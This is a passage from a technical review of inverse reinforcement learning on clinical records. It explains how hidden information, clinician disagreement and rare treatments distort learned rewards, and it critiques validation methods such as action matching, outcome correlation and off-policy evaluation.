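An ordinary IRL method would assign Y a higher reward than X and treat the quarter of cases in which doctors chose X as errors. With maximum-entropy IRL at a temperature of 1, the reward for Y would be $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than the reward for X for every patient. A policy that optimised this reward would give Y to everyone, including the patients who need X.

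The same records could come from doctors who make no mistakes but know something the researcher doesn't. Which explanation is more plausible depends on whether the researcher trusts the records or the doctors more. Benac and colleagues assume the doctors' decisions are nearly optimal and ask how much missing information would be needed to explain them.

They give each patient $n$ a set of numbers $z_n$, which represents everything the record leaves out and changes the reward for that patient. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, looks for the smallest such changes that explain the decisions:

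$$\min_{z,\theta} \sum_n \lVert z_n\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,t} \big\lVert a_{nt} - \pi^*_{\theta}(z_n, x_{nt})\big\rVert \le \zeta.$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded state of patient $n$ at time $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the treatment given, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward with parameters $\theta$. The limit $\zeta$ is the largest acceptable mismatch between the policy and the recorded decisions. If every $z_n$ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. If $z_n$ stored the patient's whole sequence of treatments, the policy could match every decision. The aim is to find how little information $z_n$ can store while keeping the mismatch within $\zeta$.

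The size of $z_n$ has to mean something for this to work. If the method could multiply $z_n$ by a weight of its own choosing, it could make $z_n$ as small as it liked by increasing the weight. Benac and colleagues therefore add the numbers directly to the reward:

$$r(z_n,x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}.$$

The base reward $\bar r$ is a neural network shared by all patients. The function $\kappa$ equals 1 when the patient's recorded state is at the centre $\mu_k$ and falls to zero further away. Each $z_{n,k,a}$ is the number of points by which treatment $a$ becomes more or less attractive for patient $n$ when the recorded state is near $\mu_k$. The size of $z_n$ is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers. It counts once per patient because one missing fact can affect many decisions.

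The algorithm has two phases. The first sets every $z_n$ to zero and learns the base reward by ordinary IRL, so that this reward explains as much as possible from the recorded data. The second freezes the base reward and fits the $z_n$ to the decisions that remain unexplained. One penalty keeps most of the $z_n$ close to zero. Another keeps the policy for $z_n = 0$ close to the one from the first phase, so the fit can improve only through the $z_n$.

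Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and hypotension records from MIMIC-IV. They generated 500 expert demonstrations for each simulated environment.

| Data | What the method could not see | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Matched with perturbations | Average size of $z_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | one yes-or-no fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
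| Navigation, two linked decisions | one yes-or-no fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent decisions | two yes-or-no facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | drug concentration and growing tumour tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | everything except the month | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
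| MIMIC-IV | anything beyond the 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| MIMIC-IV | also the most informative variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| MIMIC-IV | everything except time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, an agent moves up to a central square and then turns left or right depending on a hidden fact. Two of the tasks add a second turn, which depends on the same fact in one task and on a separate fact in the other. The percentages for navigation cover only the places where the agent turns, because ordinary IRL matched over 99% of moves elsewhere. The size of $z_n$ was about the same in the two tasks with one hidden fact and more than twice as large in the task with two hidden facts.

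The method also found where information was missing. In the cancer simulator, when only the month was visible, the method made large perturbations near months 3, 9 and 22, around which ordinary IRL predicted treatment poorly.

On the MIMIC-IV records, adding weakly predictive variables to the time variable barely changed the size, while adding the remaining variables cut it by more than half. The measure therefore seems to depend on how useful the recorded information is rather than on the number of variables. Benac and colleagues suggest that clinicians may also have used information that MIMIC-IV lacks, such as bedside assessments.

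The result is the least missing information that could explain the decisions if the clinicians were nearly optimal. It does not show what information was missing, or that any was. If clinicians made mistakes or had different goals, the method would also need perturbations to explain those decisions, and would count these perturbations as missing information. The experiments did not vary how often the expert made mistakes. Every simulated run also hid some information, so there is no result from complete records to compare with the 5.63.

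The 89.4% match on MIMIC-IV is weak support for the method. With 30 centres and four treatments, the method has 120 parameters for each stay, but the data contain only about 59 decisions per stay. The penalty keeps many of the parameters small, but the method still fits each patient's parameters to that patient's own decisions. Benac and colleagues compare the result with the 50–60% that earlier methods achieved on the same task, but those methods had no patient-specific parameters.

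The method also does not repair the learned reward. The first phase learns the base reward from the incomplete records, and the second leaves it unchanged, so any distortion from the missing information remains. The true reward in the cancer simulator is known, but the study does not report how far the base reward was from it. Minimum-perturbation IRL is therefore more useful for warning researchers about a data set than for correcting the reward they learn from it.

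### Clinicians with different goals

Suppose half the clinicians in the example ward follow reward A and the other half follow reward C, with a treatment cost of 1.5. The first group treats 60% of the time and the second 29%, so the records show treatment 44% of the time. A researcher who assumes a single reward would infer a treatment cost of 0.83, which is wrong for both groups. Under the learned reward, waiting would be the better choice, but the clinicians who follow A would disagree.

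If half the clinicians always treated and half never did, the researcher would infer a cost of exactly 0.6, at which treating and waiting are equally good. Two groups with strong opposing views would therefore look like one group with no preference.

Some IRL methods allow for disagreement by inferring several rewards. Benac and colleagues instead keep one reward and attribute the differences to missing information. In their blood pressure example, the records could also come from a quarter of doctors preferring X for everyone and the rest preferring Y. We cannot tell from the decisions alone whether the doctors made mistakes, used unrecorded information or had different goals.

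### Treatment effects distorted by hidden severity

Unrecorded severity can distort the learned reward as well as the estimated dynamics. Suppose that at each step half the patients in the ward are severely ill and half are mildly ill, regardless of their earlier severity, and that the records omit severity.

| Severity | Stable after treatment | Stable after waiting | Benefit of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
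| Severe | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Mild | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

With a treatment penalty of 0.2, treatment is worthwhile only for the severely ill. Clinicians who follow reward A perfectly treat all of them and nobody else. In their records, 60% of treated patients became stable, compared with 90% of untreated patients, so treatment appears to reduce the chance of stability by 30 percentage points.

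The records also show that clinicians treated half the patients, with no visible reason for the choice. Under maximum-entropy IRL, treating and waiting must then be equally attractive, so the treatment cost satisfies $-0.3 - c = 0$ and the learned cost is −0.3 instead of 0.2. The researcher would conclude that clinicians like treating for its own sake, even when it harms patients, although they actually used the treatment correctly.

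Leaving out severity makes careful decisions look random and reverses the apparent effect of treatment. More records would only make the estimate of −0.3 more precise. The correction in CIRL would not help either, because severity is not in the records.

A simulated test misses this problem if the method is given the true dynamics or if the data include every variable that affects treatment. To test for it, the experimenter has to let the expert see illness severity, remove severity from the demonstrations, and make the method estimate the dynamics from the remaining data.

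### Treatments that the records barely contain

If clinicians never give a treatment, maximum-entropy IRL can always fit their decisions slightly better by lowering the treatment's reward further. How low the reward ends up depends on the method's settings, not on the clinicians. A drug that the hospital did not stock would get the same low reward as one that clinicians considered dangerous. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that wrong assumptions about which options the expert had can be catastrophic.

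Rare decisions cause a milder version of the problem. If clinicians treated 60% of the time, a researcher could estimate the treatment cost to within about 0.13 points from 1,000 independent decisions. If they treated 99% of the time, the margin would be about 0.64 points, because only around ten of those decisions would be to wait.

A simulated expert that makes random mistakes will sometimes give each treatment even to patients for whom it makes no sense. Clinicians generally don't, so records from the same number of real patients can contain much less information about alternative treatments.

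### Using a learned reward under new dynamics

A learned reward can lead to the wrong treatment when the dynamics change, as reward D does in the second ward. Skalse and Abate show that a change in patients' starting conditions alone is harmless, because it does not affect whether two rewards are equivalent. Under new dynamics, a guarantee requires further assumptions, such as that the reward for one treatment is known.

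Hao and colleagues make that assumption and study how estimation errors carry over from one setting to the other. They simplified Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator to 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The first setting kept the original dynamics. For the second, they changed the effects of treatment and other clinical processes without removing any possible transitions, and used a different discount factor and temperature. They fixed the reward by using no treatment as the anchor.

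The study compared its joint approach with the usual separate approach, which fixes the learned reward before finding a policy for the second setting. The joint approach cancels the main effect of the error that arises when the algorithm does not fully solve the equations linking the reward to the expert's decisions. Errors in the estimated dynamics still carry over into the second setting under both approaches.

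The researchers gave the methods 25,000 simulated patient courses from the second setting and between 2,500 and 12,500 from the first. They averaged each result over ten data sets and ten random starts. The table shows results with 2,500 courses from the first setting. The value error is the average squared error in the total reward predicted for each state of the second setting.

| Temperature in the second setting | Value error, separate | Value error, joint | Regret, separate | Regret, joint |
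|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Joint estimation greatly improved predictions of how patients would fare, reducing value error by 87% to 92%, but it only slightly improved the treatment policy, reducing regret by 1% to 4%. At the lowest temperature, it helped most when there was little data from the first setting.

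At the lowest temperature, the error in the learned reward fell from 5.6 to 4.8, a smaller drop than in the value error. A second joint method, which started from the separate solution and learned a correction, had the same regret of 0.168 but a reward error of 18.6. Hao and colleagues attribute this larger error to poor estimates for the no-treatment option. Since that option was the anchor, an error in it affected the reward for every other treatment. The choice between the two joint methods would matter far more to an auditor than their equal regret suggests.

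This experiment used no patient data, and its expert followed exactly the formula that the method assumes. The guarantees hold only if the records from the first setting cover the states and treatments that the best policy would reach in the second setting. Joint estimation would not correct the bias from hidden severity, because that bias is an error in the dynamics, and both approaches carry it into the learned reward. The results support joint estimation when records from the first setting are scarce but otherwise sound.

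### Stress tests

An experimenter can make a simulated test more like clinical records by removing its favourable conditions. In a stress test, the experimenter increases one problem step by step and measures how the learned reward changes. The table shows a stress test for disagreement among clinicians in the example ward, where some follow reward C and the rest follow reward A. It assumes unlimited data.

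| Clinicians who follow C | Learned treatment cost (true cost under A: 0.2) | Regret under A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 4 |

The learned cost rises steadily from the start as more clinicians follow C, while regret stays at zero until about 32% do and then jumps to its maximum. At 30%, regret is still zero even though the learned cost is almost three times too high, so the test should report both measures at every level, including one with no added problem.

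Each condition needs its own variation:

- **Missing information:** remove variables that the expert used, starting with the least useful, as in the cancer experiment of Benac and colleagues. Removing an irrelevant variable as well checks that the method does not react to the number of variables alone.
- **Mistakes:** increase the error rate, and compare random mistakes with mistakes that are rarer when they cost more.
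- **Disagreement:** mix demonstrations from experts with different rewards, or change one expert's reward partway through.
- **Amount of data:** remove whole patients, and separately remove the rarest treatments. Deleting decisions at random leaves the rare treatments in the same proportion, which is too favourable.
- **Dynamics:** give the method increasingly inaccurate treatment effects, or use the learned reward in a setting where treatments work less well.

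*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this kind on 1,832 taxi journeys through a network of 7,288 road links. The researchers deleted a continuous stretch from each journey, using a deletion probability of up to 0.9 to set the average length, and repeated the process ten times. One method ignored the gaps, another filled them by listing possible routes of limited length, and the paper's own method calculated the probability of getting from one end of the gap to the other by any route.

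The methods performed about equally well below a deletion probability of 0.4. At high probabilities, the new method was clearly best, and filling the gaps with a limited set of routes was worse than ignoring them. A test with only short gaps would have missed both differences. Patient records have similar gaps, for example when a patient leaves the ward for surgery. However, a researcher can see that a stretch of time is missing, but not that a variable was never recorded.

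The taxi drivers' true reward was unknown, so Mai and colleagues judged each learned reward by how probable it made the complete journeys. This measure can miss errors in the reward. On the complete data, the rewards learned by two algorithms fitted the journeys almost equally well, although one of the four weights differed by about 6%.

Some problems are worse in combination than alone. Hidden severity reversed the sign of the treatment cost because it affected both the apparent decisions and the apparent effects of treatment. Given the true average effect of 30 percentage points, the method would have returned a cost of 0.3, close to the true 0.2. After testing each problem alone, the experimenter should therefore hide a variable and make the method estimate the dynamics in the same run.

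A method can also pass in simulation because the test is too easy. In the cancer simulator, ordinary IRL matched 87.9% of decisions when it could see only the month. On MIMIC-IV, it matched 63.2% with all the recorded variables. The gap is partly because the simulator has two treatment options and the MIMIC-IV task has four, but the hardest simulated setting still seems much easier than the records. An experimenter could add problems to a simulator with four treatments until ordinary IRL does about as badly as it does on the records, and then measure the error in the learned reward.

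### What stress tests cannot cover

A simulator could reproduce the 63.2% match without showing why the match is so poor, because mistakes, missing information and disagreement can all produce it. These problems distort the reward in different directions. In the example ward, disagreement raised the learned treatment cost to 0.83, while hidden severity lowered it to −0.3. The experimenter can use the simulator to measure the damage from any chosen mixture of problems, but not to find out which mixture is in the records. Measuring how strongly an unrecorded variable influenced clinicians would require collecting data on that variable.

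Experimenters can also test only the problems they think of. For example, a clinician may delay a treatment because the ward is short of nurses or the family has asked for time. The recorded time of a drug may be when a nurse charted it, not when the doctor decided on it. Experimenters who know about these possibilities can add them to the simulator, but they can't know whether they have missed others.

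The simulated expert always has a reward function because the experimenter wrote one. Clinicians may follow a protocol or habit in some situations and weigh goals in others. An inverse reinforcement learning method will return a reward function in either case, and testing in simulation cannot show whether the clinicians had one.

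## What can be checked on patient records, where no true reward exists?

With patient records, researchers can't measure a learned reward's regret or its distance from the true reward, so they use substitutes. They check whether the reward predicts clinicians' decisions, whether clinicians find it sensible, whether it is higher for patients who do well, and whether repeating the analysis gives the same answer. They also estimate how a policy based on the reward would perform.

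### Action matching

Action matching measures how often the learned policy's choices agree with clinicians' decisions for patients left out of the training data. It can expose a badly wrong reward such as C, whose best policy matched only 40% of decisions by clinicians who treat 60% of the time.

However, rewards with the same best policy all get the same score. Rewards A and B both match 60% of decisions, and so does A with its treatment cost raised from 0.2 to 0.5. Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of only the top choice can separate some of these rewards. Under maximum-entropy IRL with a temperature of 1, A predicts treatment 60% of the time with a cost of 0.2 and about 52% of the time with a cost of 0.5, so 1,000 independent decisions would nearly always show which cost fits better. This scoring still can't separate A from B, because they predict identical probabilities.

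*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) shows how hard a matching score can be to interpret. The study used 707 MIMIC-III admissions in which patients received both mechanical ventilation and the sedative propofol. Every ten minutes, the learned policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and picked one of four sedation levels. It matched 99.7% of the ventilator decisions in the test data, which covered 141 admissions and about 150,100 steps. But clinicians rarely change a ventilator's status from one ten-minute step to the next. If they switched it on or off twice per admission on average, a rule that always kept the current status would match 99.8% of the decisions.

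The method learned weights for the reward's seven terms. The policy matched 53.9% of the joint decisions on ventilation and sedation with the learned weights and 53.5% with equal weights, a difference of about four of the more than 1,000 decisions per admission. With three sets of random weights, it matched only 14% to 24%, so action matching could rule those out. It could barely distinguish the learned weights from equal ones, even though the learned weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.28.

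Agreement can also vary between groups of patients, which an average score does not show. For sedation, the policy matched 44.5% of decisions for patients whom clinicians intubated once and successfully took off the ventilator, and 63.4% for patients whom they intubated more than once. The policy therefore agreed more often with the treatment that Yu and colleagues regard as less expert.

### Why copying can score as well as learning a reward

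*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced a method called AVRIL, whose formula shows how little action matching depends on the reward. AVRIL trains two neural networks together. One produces a probability distribution $q$ over the reward in each state, and the other produces the $Q$ values that determine the policy. Training maximises

$$\sum \left[\ln \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big) + \lambda \ln q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)\right],$$

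where the sum runs over the recorded decisions.

The first term is the log-probability of the clinician's decision, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the clinician is assumed to choose. The second term keeps the reward distribution close to a starting assumption $p$, which has a mean of zero. The third term links the networks by rising with the probability that the reward network assigns to $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$, the immediate reward implied by the policy's values.

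The first term alone is behavioural cloning, which simply copies clinicians' actions. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the policy network would still learn to copy clinicians as well as it could. But the reward network would have no link to their decisions, so its best solution would be an average reward of zero everywhere. Action matching would not reveal that the learned reward was uninformative.

The researchers tested AVRIL on two daily decisions in MIMIC-III, whether to ventilate a patient and which combination of ventilation and antibiotics to give. AVRIL had the highest accuracy on both, by a small margin. For the ventilation decision, they also measured how often a model gives a ventilated case a higher probability of ventilation than an unventilated one. Every method, including plain copying of clinicians' decisions, scored between 0.90 and 0.92.

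### Training a new policy on the learned reward

In a harder check from the same study, the researchers treated AVRIL's learned reward as the true one and used it to train a new policy from the existing records. The new policy matched clinicians' decisions well, though not quite as well as AVRIL's own policy. The reward must therefore contain information about the decisions, which the original matching score could not show. In Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, the AIRL rewards failed a similar check, even though the policies trained alongside them had performed well.

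Because the new policy learns from clinicians' records, some of its agreement with clinicians might come from the data rather than the learned reward. A researcher could measure this by repeating the training with a constant reward and with one shuffled between patients. The policy trained on the learned reward should agree with clinicians much more than either of these.

Even a reward that passes may only restate the clinicians' habits. For example, a reward could give each action the logarithm of its frequency in that state. In the example ward, treating would earn $\ln 0.6 \approx -0.51$ and waiting would earn $\ln 0.4 \approx -0.92$. Under maximum-entropy IRL, this reward reproduces the 60% treatment rate exactly, although it doesn't depend on whether patients become stable. One of AVRIL's findings has the same ambiguity. In a patient with otherwise average measurements, the reward for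 ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below average. Clinicians may have been trying to raise blood oxygen, or the reward may only describe when they ventilate.

### Agreement with guidelines and clinical judgement

People can inspect a readable reward directly and catch gross errors, such as when Chang and colleagues' linear model learned a reward that favored lower systolic pressure in hypotension treatment. Inspection is less useful for judging the size of a weight, because few clinicians have a number in mind to compare it with.

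Judging the reward by action matching would have led Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez to discard it. The imitation policy they started from matched 73.7% of decisions, while their neural-network reward matched 71% and their readable decision tree matched 64%. They accepted a lower match rate so that an intensivist could check the tree.

The tree divided each of five variables into low, medium and high ranges, giving 243 combinations, about 73 of which had rewards clearly different from zero. The intensivist agreed with the broad pattern, which rewarded higher blood pressure and urine output, but the boundary for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected. This could make sense if clinicians act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. The boundaries for heart rate, lactate and creatinine also differed from his own, but he suggested that this was reasonable because vasopressors and fluids mainly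 target blood pressure and urine output.

The general trends for those three variables matched the intensivist's idea of better health, and the researchers suggested that clinicians might be protecting them implicitly. The reward therefore gained support where these variables matched his view, but a mismatch hardly counted against it. He did object to some of the intermediate rewards, which penalised creatinine more than blood pressure. His objection was useful, but it came from one person who knew which reward he was judging. Clinicians had also helped choose the five variables, so the tree was bound to contain sensible ones.

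In the ventilation study, agreement with guidelines was largely built in. Yu and colleagues based the reward terms on one hospital's guidelines for taking patients off ventilators and restricted every weight to between 0 and 1. The method could therefore show that clinicians cared little about a guideline's aim, but not that they pursued the opposite.

The paper found that age, heart rate and breathing rate most influenced the policy, and concluded from this that clinicians attend more to heart rate and breathing rate than to measures of oxygenation. The policy with equal weights had the same top three variables, so the finding does not depend on the weights learned from clinicians.

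They also concluded that doctors give high priority to avoiding extra hours on the ventilator, since the term for each extra hour had the largest weight, 0.28. However, the published formula adds this term to the reward when a patient stays on the ventilator, which may be a misprint. If the program used the formula as printed, the learned reward favoured keeping patients ventilated, the reverse of the reported conclusion.

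This example shows the danger of accepting a reward because its description sounds plausible. Rejecting every surprising reward would be just as bad, especially in an audit. If researchers treat every disagreement between a learned reward and the guidelines as an error in the method, they can never find that clinicians depart from the guidelines.

A better test would be a blinded comparison in which several clinicians see the learned reward alongside decoys, such as a version with two signs reversed and one learned from shuffled treatments, and choose the one that best describes their practice. If the clinicians first wrote down the trade-offs they expected, a mismatch would also be harder to explain away.

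### Association with patient outcomes

Another check is to add up the learned reward over each patient's stay and correlate the total with survival or recovery. A reward that gives higher totals to patients who die would be a poor treatment goal. Two studies from 2026 used this check in detail, although neither learned its reward from clinicians' actions.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had a language model write candidate reward functions for sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. They then selected among the candidates using three correlations with the total reward:

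- **Survival:** the correlation with a score that combines survival and the share of time for which an organ failure score stays near its starting value.
- **Confidence:** the negative of the correlation with the average time since each measurement, so a reward does worse if it gives high totals to patients with out-of-date data.
- **Competence:** the correlation with improvement in the patient's measurements minus a penalty for the dose.

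For sepsis, the final reward scored 0.68, 0.57 and 0.69 on the three qualities. But the researchers had instructed the language model to build these qualities into the reward, so the scores partly show that it followed instructions. As written, the survival score gives fewer points to a patient whose organ function improves well beyond its starting level than to one whose organ function stays the same.

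The reward itself has the form

$$R = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\,C(a_t),$$

where $\Phi$ is a health score that shrinks over time and $C$ is the cost of treatment. The first two terms are potential shaping. Over a whole stay, they cancel except for the health scores at the beginning and end, so the best policy depends only on the final health score and the treatments given. If the final score counted as zero, the best policy would be never to treat anyone. The three correlations cannot reveal this because they use the stays that clinicians produced, and the reward's best policy might produce very different ones.

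Shaping creates a more general problem for this check. Suppose a researcher starts with a reward of zero everywhere and adds shaping, using the patient's estimated risk of death as the potential. If the potential is zero at the end of the stay, each patient's total reward is the negative of their estimated risk of death on admission. This total would correlate with survival, yet every treatment policy would be equally good under this reward.

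In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a language model read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and rated each patient's course from 1 to 5. Three clinicians reviewed 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with one another. The researchers then trained a reward network on pairs of patients, so that the better-rated patient in each pair would tend to have the higher total reward.

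The table shows the rank correlations between total reward and outcome. Organ-support-free days are days in the first week on which the patient was alive without a ventilator, vasopressors or dialysis.

| Reward | Organ-support-free days | Death in hospital | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| Organ failure score and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
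| Learned from shuffled ratings | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The shuffled ratings are a good control because they show that the training procedure does not create the correlations by itself. However, the language model rated patients who died 1 or 2 and survivors 3 to 5, so the correlation with death was partly built in. The summaries also described the patient's condition at discharge. The result for organ-support-free days is the most informative of the three.

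Tan and colleagues also compared treatment policies by testing whether patients did worse when clinicians departed further from a policy's advice. Patients did do worse, even after adjustment for age, initial severity and several other factors. But a useless policy that recommends no treatment for anyone could show the same pattern, because clinicians depart from it most when patients are very ill and need high doses. The researchers used a random policy as a control and found weak or inconsistent associations, but a policy that never treats would have been a harder test.

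A more basic objection for IRL is that a reward that predicts survival may not be the one clinicians pursue. A reward that gives younger patients more points would probably predict survival, but making patients younger is not a goal of treatment. Clinicians caring for a dying patient may be aiming for comfort, and this check would count against a reward that reflects that aim. Association with outcomes is useful when the reward will guide a new treatment policy, but it is weak evidence about what clinicians were trying to achieve.

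### Off-policy evaluation

The usual method of off-policy evaluation, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, write the estimate for $n$ patients as

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \omega_t^{(k)}\, r_t^{(k)}, \qquad \omega_t^{(k)} = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

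The off-policy evaluation formula contains the reward $r$, so a researcher has to choose a reward before evaluating anything. Choosing the learned reward makes the evaluation circular. In the example ward, clinicians who treat 60% of the time earn −3.4 points under reward C, and a policy that always waits earns 2. Off-policy evaluation with reward C would show a gain of 5.4 points, but switching to that policy loses 2.4 points under the true reward A.

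Tan and colleagues avoided the method for this reason, since each of their policies came from a different reward. Xu and colleagues scored every policy with one separate reward generated by another language model. This makes the comparison consistent, but the result depends on whether the scoring reward is right. In all three tasks, every learned policy scored far above the clinicians, including the policies trained only on survival, which the researchers consider a poor reward. One possible explanation is that the scoring reward doesn't reflect what clinicians value.

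The weights also become unstable when the new policy differs from what clinicians did. Suppose the new policy always treats, while clinicians treated 60% of the time. After 20 steps, only about one patient in 27,000 would have been treated every time, and that patient's weight would be about 27,000. A group the size of Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's, with 16,502 patients, would more likely than not include no such patient. If clinicians had treated 95% of the time, more than a third of patients would qualify, each with a weight below 3. The method is therefore most reliable for policies that stay close to existing practice.

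Weighted importance sampling reduces the instability by dividing each weight by the average weight. Yu and Huang correctly describe the resulting estimate as biased but consistent, meaning that the bias disappears as the number of patients grows. Xu and colleagues mistakenly call it unbiased. Doubly robust methods add a model of the expected reward, so the weights only have to correct that model's errors. If the model is good, this also reduces the instability.

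The effective sample size indicates how much usable data remains after weighting. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, learned a sepsis reward after sorting clinicians' decisions by quality, and compared the resulting policies with several others:

| Policy | Effective sample size (treatment decisions) | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 37,915 | 9.40 |
| Best *Smart Imitator* version | 860 | 20.40 |
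| Neural fitted Q iteration | 80 | 12.80 |
| Dueling double deep Q-learning | 1,266 | 3.47 |

The learned policies' estimates use the equivalent of 0.2% to 3.3% of the clinicians' decisions. The policy with the second-highest return in the table has an effective sample size of 80. With samples this small, an apparent advantage over clinicians could depend on a few unusual patients.

Perera and colleagues also estimate that their best policy would reduce mortality from 21.4% to 11.9%. They obtained these figures by grouping patient courses by expected return and averaging the mortality in each group. Patients with high expected returns may have been less ill, so the figures do not show how many would survive under a new policy.

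Even a reliable estimate could not show whether the clinicians were pursuing the learned reward, which is what an auditor wants to know. It could show that the reward leads to poor treatment by some other standard.

### Stability across resamples, starts and hospitals

A researcher can also relearn the reward from resampled data or from different random starting values. Resampling should select whole patients, because decisions about the same patient are related. As in a simulated test, the researcher has to give all the rewards the same anchor and scale before comparing them.

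If the learned reward changes greatly between runs, the data or the training does not determine it. In the hypotension study, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found that combinations with very high or very low rewards were similar across runs, while the order of the intermediate ones varied. This suggests treating the extremes as findings but leaving the order of the intermediate combinations unresolved. In the ventilation study, the starting weights affected how efficiently the method learned, but Yu and colleagues report only one final set of weights. The final weights from many starts would have helped readers judge the claimed priorities.

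AVRIL estimates uncertainty from the variance of its reward distribution, without refitting. In a small grid with a known reward, the uncertainty was highest in squares the expert had rarely visited. On patient records, high uncertainty could be a reason not to rely on the reward for rare conditions.

Stability across runs does not show that a learned reward is correct, because every run can share the same error. A method that always returned zero would be perfectly stable, and in the hidden-severity example every run shares the false treatment penalty of −0.3.

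Data from another hospital provide a stronger check because treatment practices and recording errors may differ. Tan and colleagues retrained their reward using only variables available in both databases, then applied it unchanged to 4,404 sepsis patients in Amsterdam. Its associations with outcomes followed the same pattern as in Boston. The new policies they trained on the Amsterdam data also ranked in the same order, although the effects were smaller. This is good evidence that the reward tracks recovery in more than one hospital, but it does not show that doctors in either hospital pursue that reward.

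For IRL, a researcher could use a reward learned in one hospital to predict decisions in another where treatment works differently. This can show whether the reward captures the clinicians' goal or only their habits. In the second example ward, where treatment helps less, reward A predicts that clinicians will treat about 48% of the time, while the reward based on the logarithms of treatment frequencies still predicts 60%. The test requires good estimates of the treatment effects in both hospitals, and a failed prediction might also mean that clinicians in the two hospitals have different goals.

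### A simulator fitted to the same records

Finally, a researcher can test against a known reward by building a simulator from the patient records under study. The test follows the usual steps for simulation, but the demonstrations should match the records in number of patients, lengths of stay and missing measurements. The simulated expert should also give each treatment about as often as the clinicians did, and the IRL analysis should use the same settings as on the real data.

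Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had a suitable patient model, built from similar recorded cases, but tested known rewards only on their two toy tasks. The AVRIL study also used a small grid for its comparison with a known reward. Neither test shows whether the method it evaluated could recover a reward from data like MIMIC-III.

The ventilation study would be a good candidate for this check. A researcher could simulate 707 admissions with an expert who gives all seven reward terms equal weight. If the method returned 0.28 for time on the ventilator and 0.02 for reintubation, similar to the weights it learned from real doctors, we could infer little about the doctors' priorities from those learned weights. If it returned nearly equal weights, the original finding would be more credible.

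The researcher can also use the simulator to test how well action matching and stability substitute for distance from the true reward on a particular data set. The researcher can learn rewards from many simulated experts, calculate each reward's action matching and stability, and compare these scores with its distance from the true reward. If the worse of two rewards often scores 0.4 percentage points higher on action matching, the researcher should not rely on a difference of that size in the real records.

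This check is circular because the simulator has the same flaws as the records it is fitted to. In the hidden-severity example, treated patients became stable less often than untreated ones, so treatment would be harmful in the fitted simulator. Suppose the researcher sets the true treatment cost in this simulator to −0.3, the value learned from the records. The simulated clinicians would then treat half their patients, as the real ones did, and the method would recover −0.3 exactly. It would pass the test even though the real clinicians' treatment cost was 0.2.

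A researcher who used the same patient model in the simulator and the IRL method would also commit the inverse crime. The researcher can reduce the overlap by building the simulator from a different kind of model, preferably one fitted to patients whose records the method does not use. If a variable such as severity was not recorded, the researcher would still have to add it to the simulator by hand, guess how strongly it affected treatment and recovery, and repeat the test over a range of guesses.
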